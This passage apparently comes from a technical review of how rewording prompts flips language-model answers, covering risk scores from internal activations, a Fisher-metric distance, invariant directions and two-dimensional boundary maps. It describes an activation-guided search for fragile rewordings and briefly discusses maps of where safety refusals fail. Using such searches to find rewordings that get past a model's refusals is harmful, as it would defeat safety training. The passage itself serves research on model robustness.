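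The linear estimate used the state at the last token of the prompt, halfway through Qwen's layers. It gave the fraction of the margin that each rewrite should use up, so a value above 1 predicted a flip. Almost none of the values exceeded 1, although about one rewrite in 12 caused an error.

The estimate was also poor at ranking rewrites by risk. The table gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failing rewrite receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

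| Predictor | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear estimate at middle layer | 0.68 | – |
| Margin on the original question | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Margin, displacement and amplification | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The last row adds two measurements from later layers. Displacement is the distance between the states for the original and the rewrite at one layer (layer 52 of 64 in Qwen). Amplification is how many times larger that distance is at a later layer, here layer 54. Hu and colleagues fitted the combined score on some questions and kinds of rewrite and tested it on others. But they chose the layers using the same collection of questions, which may have raised the results slightly.

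Displacement and amplification also helped explain why one rewrite of a question fails when another doesn't. The original margin can't explain this because it is the same for both rewrites. When a failing and a successful rewrite of the same question were compared, the failing one had the larger displacement 68% of the time and the larger amplification 78% of the time. Combining the two measurements identified the failing rewrite 81% of the time.

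The advantage over the margin didn't carry over fully to a second dataset of logical reading questions. For Qwen, the combined score reached 0.93, while the margin alone reached 0.96. The combined score also predicted an average failure rate of 10%, but the actual rate was 2.5%. Only 15 rewrites failed, so neither figure is precise. A different way of combining the same measurements reached 0.98, but the researchers developed it after seeing the first result.

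Some of the original rewrites may have changed the questions' meaning. An AI-assisted check of 600 rewrites rejected more than half of them, including all the rewrites of three of the six kinds. Qwen failed about as often on the rejected rewrites (7.4%) as on the accepted ones (8.6%), so the check may have been too strict. The combined score worked almost equally well on both groups.

### Why the linear estimate falls short

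A later experiment suggests why the linear estimate failed. Hu and colleagues took the last prompt token's state at layer 54 from each rewrite and inserted it into the run on the original question. The gradient predicted the resulting change in the margin with an average error of 0.18 points, but that change differed from the effect of the full rewrite by an average of 0.39 points. At this layer, the larger source of error was therefore that one token's state leaves out differences elsewhere in the prompt.

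The linear estimate was much more useful at this depth. Adding it to the combined score raised the AUROC on the reading questions from 0.97 to 1.00, although this test included only 14 failures. The estimate requires the right answer and the activations for both versions of the question, so it is better suited to explaining known failures than to predicting new ones.

The direction of the change in state matters as well as its size. In another test, the researchers kept a rewrite's displacement and amplification the same but replaced the direction of part of its change in state with that from another rewrite of the same question that had the opposite outcome. This corrected 33 of 44 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for random directions. Giving successful rewrites a direction from a failed one turned 34% of them into failures, compared with about 1% for random directions.

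### The same rewrite in another answer order

The direction that causes a failure depends on details as small as the order of the answer options. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen on 538 rewrites of reading questions, each with the options in four different orders. They included only questions whose original wording Qwen answered correctly in every order. Of the 32 rewrites that caused an error, 28 did so in only one order, three in two, one in three, and none in all four.

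This is only slightly more consistent than chance. The rewrites failed in 1.7% of tests, so if each result were independent, we would expect about one rewrite to fail in more than one order, but four did. An investigator who finds a rewording that causes an error therefore shouldn't assume that the wording causes errors in general.

The researchers also tried to undo the failures. They measured how one attention layer's output differed between the original question and the rewrite, then added that difference to the run on the rewrite. This corrected 16 of 37 failures. Random changes of the same size worked in none of 148 trials, and changes taken from other questions with the same correct letter worked in ten of 148. The 16 corrections came from the original question with its options in the same order. When the researchers instead copied the layer's output from a different order, the model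 chose that order's correct letter 25% of the time. Those copies changed the activations much more, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the output partly encodes a letter as well as the content of the answer.

### A search guided by internal measurements

If displacement and amplification predict failures, a search can use them to find fragile rewordings without using the model's answers. Hu and colleagues tried this on 241 new MMLU questions that Qwen had answered correctly. A language model wrote rewordings, an automatic check removed those that changed the task, and the program kept the four with the highest risk scores for each question. It then generated variations of these and repeated the selection for three rounds, scoring 25,691 rewordings in total. The researchers looked at Qwen's answers only after the search finished.

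Of the final 964 rewordings, 20.0% caused an error, compared with 2.5% of a control group. That eightfold difference overstates the benefit of searching, because the control group consisted of the rewordings with the lowest risk scores. The first selection, before any further rounds, already had a failure rate of 12.6%, so the three rounds raised it by a factor of about 1.6.

The search saves little computation, because calculating a rewording's risk score requires running 54 of the model's 64 layers. It is mainly useful for testing whether the score works on rewordings chosen without seeing the answers. The score did work, with an AUROC of 0.89 among the final rewordings.

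The researchers also hoped to find a new kind of rewrite that causes errors on many questions. They sorted the edits into 12 groups by their descriptions, but the group most associated with high risk was only about 1.08 times as common as expected. Most groups were specific to one subject or mixed several kinds of change. The boundary may not follow the usual linguistic categories, or the generator and the grouping method may have missed a pattern.

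### Measuring distance by the change in output

Another approach is to measure the distance between prompts by how differently the model responds to them. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, do this with the Fisher metric, a standard way to measure small changes in a probability distribution. A small change δ to the embeddings of a prompt's tokens changes the score of each possible next token. The squared length of δ is

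Σ p(v)·c(v)²,

where p(v) is the probability of token v, and c(v) is the change in its score minus the average change, weighted by probability. Subtracting the average matters because raising every score equally leaves the probabilities the same.

With only two possible tokens, the length is |Δ|√(p(1 − p)), where Δ is the change in the gap between their scores and p is the probability of one of them. A change of 0.2 has a length of 0.1 when the tokens are tied, but only 0.02 when one of them has a probability of 99%. The metric therefore gives more weight to changes near a boundary.

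The researchers wrote 200 short messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token with another that had a similar embedding. For every pair of versions, they compared several measures of distance with the change in the probabilities of the reply's first token. The table gives the average rank correlation for two small models.

| Distance between prompts | Qwen3 0.6B | GPT-2 small |
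|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher metric at one prompt | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher metric averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher metric along the line between them | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The last measure adds up the Fisher lengths of small steps along a straight line from one prompt's embeddings to the other's. It works best because the model's sensitivity changes along that line. Halfway along, the sensitivity was typically about 1.6 times as high as at the ends for Qwen and about four times as high for GPT-2. The points in between don't correspond to real tokens, so no user could type them.

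The last measure's good result isn't surprising, since many small changes in the output should add up to roughly the total change. It also takes six special passes through the model for each pair, whereas running the edited prompt once gives the exact answer. It would be more practical to use the metric at the original prompt to predict which edits will have the largest effect. For GPT-2, this prediction had a correlation of 0.35 with the actual change, compared with 0.06 for ordinary distance. For Qwen, the two were nearly equal (0.22 and 0.21). As in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, a linear estimate made at the starting point misses much of what happens on the way to a different prompt.

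Replacing function words, such as prepositions and pronouns, usually changed the output most. In Qwen, the median change was 0.40 for function words, 0.21 for word endings, and 0.34 for other substitutions. The order was the same in GPT-2, but the differences were smaller (0.27, 0.20, and 0.22).

These edits weren't chosen to preserve meaning, so a large change in behavior isn't necessarily a failure. In the message "someone stole my card can you shut it down", the most disruptive edit for Qwen replaced "you" with the French "Vous". The model then replied in French, which was arguably reasonable because it had been told to respond in the customer's language. Changing "shut" to "shuts" had almost no effect.

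### Directions that stay fixed under rewording

Rewording a sentence changes a model's internal state, but some parts of the state may stay nearly the same. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for these parts in nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with a starting sentence, 20 paraphrases of it and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", a paraphrase was another way to ask for the language, and a sentence with a different meaning was a question about the currency.

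For each group, they searched for directions v that maximize

(variation along v when the meaning changes) / (variation along v when only the wording changes).

Half of the sentences were used to find the directions and the other half to test them. The test replaced the part of the starting sentence's state that lies along these directions with the corresponding part from another sentence, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The change was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a different meaning, and almost 1 when it came from another group.

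This suggests that the directions carry information about meaning that the model uses. But the method selects directions in which paraphrases differ little, so swapping between paraphrases probably changes the state less. A comparison using changes of equal size would be more convincing. The rest of the state also carries more than wording. Replacing it changed the output too, by similar amounts for paraphrases and for sentences with different meanings.

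The results are compatible with Liu and Chu's finding that rewordings move further apart in later layers, because a state can move a long way overall while changing little in a few directions. Dasgupta and colleagues found these directions separately for each group of sentences and don't claim that one set works for all prompts.

Hu and colleagues found that the directions that would undo different rewrites overlapped somewhat between prompts. In Gemma, their average cosine similarity was 0.47 for rewrites of the same kind and 0.34 for different kinds, while unrelated directions in such a large space would average close to zero. However, this overlap was of little use for repairs. Moving the state in a direction taken from another question corrected only about 5% of failures, compared with three of 24 (12.5%) when the direction came from the question itself.

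Prompts therefore share mostly statistical regularities. An answer flips more often when its margin is small, when its internal state moves further, or when that state amplifies the change more. This also holds for kinds of rewrite that the predictor wasn't trained on, and adding the kind of rewrite as an input didn't improve the predictor's ranking. But the direction that causes a flip depends on the question, its wording and even the order of its answers, so there is no evidence that a single direction leads across the boundary from every prompt.

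### What two-dimensional maps hide

Researchers often draw boundaries as flat maps, which can make them look simpler or more chaotic than they are. For example, *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) maps slices through the space of internal states, around a point constructed so that a model's top two tokens are almost tied. About 16% of adjacent cells on the maps had different predictions, and the regions were broken into many fragments.

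The changes between cells were tiny, so the maps show what happens very close to a tie, not what surrounds a typical prompt. Regions that look separate on a slice may also be connected outside it, just as a cut through a bent pipe can show two separate rings. A few planes also can't establish the paper's conclusion that the instability pervades all 4,096 dimensions of the space.

The other method places prompts on a plane and fills in the gaps between them. Liang, Wu and colleagues mapped the decision potential for harmful requests this way and found that the surface was flatter and smoother after safety training. They interpret the wide, low areas as regions where the model strongly favors refusing. But under their definition, a low potential means that the top two responses are almost equally probable. These could be two wordings of a refusal, or a refusal and a harmful answer, and the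 map doesn't show which.

They point out that flattening the space doesn't affect the height of the surface. That is true at the prompts they measured, but the surface between them is interpolated. Two prompts that are close together on the plane may also have little in common, a problem shared by the grid of failed refusals described earlier.

A flat map can be complete if the input has only two features, such as age and education in the income task used to test models' explanations of their own boundaries. For ordinary prompts, a flat map leaves out most of the neighborhood, because a grid cell has only four adjacent cells, far fewer than the number of single-token edits to even a short prompt.
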